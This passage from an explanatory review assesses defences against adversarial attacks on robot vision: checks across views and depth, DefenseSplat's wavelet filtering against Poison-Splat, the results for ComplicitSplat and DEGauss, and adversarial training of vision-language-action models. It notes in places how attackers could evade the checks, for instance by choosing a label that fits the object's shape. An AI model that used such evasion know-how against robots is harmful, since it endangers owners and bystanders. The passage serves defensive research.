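A mapping robot could also compare the views it already has of an object. If the object looks like a table from the front and a chair from three other sides, the software could store neither label until it has more evidence. This would catch a pattern that works from only one direction, but it would be less useful against an object designed for many viewpoints. Of the 100 photographs of the printed turtle, 82 were labelled "rifle" and 2 "turtle", so a vote would have chosen "rifle". The software could treat the 18 photographs not labelled "rifle" as a warning, but labels for ordinary objects also vary, so a strict rule would cause many false alarms.

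Software can also compare details instead of labels across views. *DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many points software could match between views of a scene, using both clean photographs and ones the attack had digitally altered. The attack greatly reduced matching in fine detail and had less effect on broad areas of colour. The researchers used this measurement to understand the attack, not to detect it. A painted chair would probably pass a test based on such matching, because the pattern is physically on the chair and appears in the right place from every side.

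Depth could provide more independent evidence, since paint doesn't change an object's shape. A typical chair has a seat about 45 centimetres above the floor and a back above that, while a dining table has a flat top at about 75 centimetres. Software that recognised objects by shape could flag the label on AdvOF's recoloured chair as doubtful. It might also detect that a flat card with "cup" written on it isn't a cup, if it used the original depth readings and not a map made of five-centimetre cubes. An attacker could respond by choosing a wrong label that suits the shape, such as "sofa" for a wide armchair, or by changing the shape as well.

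A third check would compare a stored label with a new image before the robot acts. As with the printed labels, this would help mainly if the altered object was no longer there. None of these comparisons would stop a robot that sees everything correctly from pulling out a book that supports something heavy.

### Protecting a splat map

Qiao and colleagues designed DefenseSplat for robots and online services that build Gaussian splat models from photographs. They tested it against Poison-Splat, an attack that adds small changes to the photographs so that the software creates far too many splats. The model looks worse and takes more time and memory to build.

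DefenseSplat uses a wavelet transform, which separates the broad areas of an image from its fine detail. In the simplest version, the software replaces each block of four pixels with their average and three differences: left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal against the other. Take a plain grey block in which every pixel has the value 100:

| Change to the block | Pixel values | Average | Diagonal difference | After removing the differences |
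|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Fine noise | 110, 90, 90, 110 | 100 | 10 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Broad recolouring | 132, 132, 132, 132 | 132 | 0 | 132, 132, 132, 132 |

Removing the differences restores the noisy block but not the recoloured one. DefenseSplat filters the noise in the fine detail, keeps the broad content and builds the splat model from the filtered photographs. On one standard collection of attacked scenes, this reduced the number of splats from 5.91 million to 2.24 million and the training time from about 61 minutes to 34. The finished models also matched the scenes more closely, and the researchers report no large loss of quality on clean photographs.

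Hull and colleagues later tested the defence against ComplicitSplat, which gives an object a false appearance from chosen directions. They also tested DEGauss, in which the owner of a splat makes small changes to it before publishing, meant to disrupt any later attempt to edit the scene. The table shows how often detectors recognised the objects.

| Scene and disguise | Before attack | After attack | With DefenseSplat | With DEGauss |
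|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car as grass | 52.8% | 24.8% | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| Car as road | 52.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 3.6% |
| Stop sign with a ball | 82.5% | 28.8% | 46.7% | 57.1% |
| All six scenes tested | 70.1% | 25.6% | 28.3% | 26.7% |

Overall, DefenseSplat recovered 6.1% of the lost detections and DEGauss 2.5%. DEGauss recovered about half of the loss for the stop sign, but the car was almost never detected. The comparison doesn't include defended scenes without an attack, so it can't rule out that DEGauss's own changes made the car harder to recognise.

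Hull and colleagues found no public code for either defence, so they wrote their own versions and checked them against the published results. Their version of DefenseSplat reproduced the reported reduction in splats and improvement in image quality, so a faulty copy is unlikely to explain its poor performance. DefenseSplat was designed to remove the fine noise that Poison-Splat adds, whereas a car disguised as grass has a large area of the wrong colour, like the last block in the wavelet example.

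The same difference matters for real objects. If someone painted a car's roof to look like grass, DefenseSplat would leave most of the colour in place. DEGauss would have nothing to disrupt, because the painter doesn't edit the splat.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to a model's training data. Lu, Chen and colleagues tried this on four vision-language-action models in *Phantom Menace*. Their attacks interfered with the robot's sensors with tools such as lasers, electromagnetic signals and ultrasound, so the results are only indirect evidence about altered objects. Attacked examples made up 30% of the training data and came from six camera attacks at randomly chosen strengths.

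Lu and colleagues report that the defence lowers success rates on tasks without an attack by about 3% on average. Their results for individual models and task groups give a smaller average drop of 1.4 percentage points, but the effect varied. π0's success rate on the Long tasks of the LIBERO simulator fell from 85.2% to 77.4%, while the π0-fast version improved slightly overall.

The benefit of training also varied widely. Under medium ultrasound interference, which blurs the camera image, OpenVLA's average success rate rose from almost zero to 44.4%. On the Long tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's rate under the same attack rose from 36.2% to 92.2%. Light projection, in which the attacker projects a false picture into the scene or onto the lens, is probably the closest of the six camera attacks to an altered object. Training helped OpenVLA least against this attack, raising its average success rate only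 from 42.5% to 45.2%.

The researchers tested the retrained models only in simulation, on the same six kinds of attack used to retrain them. They didn't recompute the attacks to exploit weaknesses in the retrained models. Goel and colleagues' retraining on altered USB plugs has a similar limit.

Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about surface patterns, although they tested classifiers rather than robot policies. In the object tests, training on patched images worked well against the 3D texture attack but much less well against the adaptive one. On faces, the same kind of training lowered accuracy without an attack from 88.86% to 79.55% and did not protect against impersonation by the attack designed for several angles. The benefits and drawbacks of adversarial training depend on the task, so the small average loss of performance in Lu and colleagues' tests may not hold for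 a model trained against painted objects.

Chen and colleagues suggest training on more varied scenes and blocking implausible or harmful actions by limiting how a robot's joints may move together. They tested neither idea. Limits on movement could stop an arm from swinging wildly, but would probably not stop a gripper from closing two centimetres to the side of a bowl, because the movement itself is ordinary.

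### Demonstrations and malicious incidents

The physical attacks on robots discussed here were demonstrations by researchers, who chose the objects and controlled the tests. Lu and colleagues, for example, attacked their own Panda arm after fitting the models to the arm with an hour of recordings. The sticker tests on four car models sold in the United States were also planned experiments, but they came closer to ordinary use because the researchers hadn't built or trained the cars' software.

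None of these studies documents a malicious attack that used an altered object against a robot in everyday use. The studies weren't designed to find such attacks, so they can't show that none has happened.

An attack could also be hard to recognise. Robot arms fail with ordinary objects too, so an owner who sees an arm drop a bowl has little reason to suspect the bowl's colours. To tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, an investigator would probably need the altered object, a normal copy of it and the robot's camera images. If the attacker has taken the object away, a robot with a semantic map may still hold the false label. A vision-language-action model stores no such label, so there may be nothing left to examine unless someone has saved the images.
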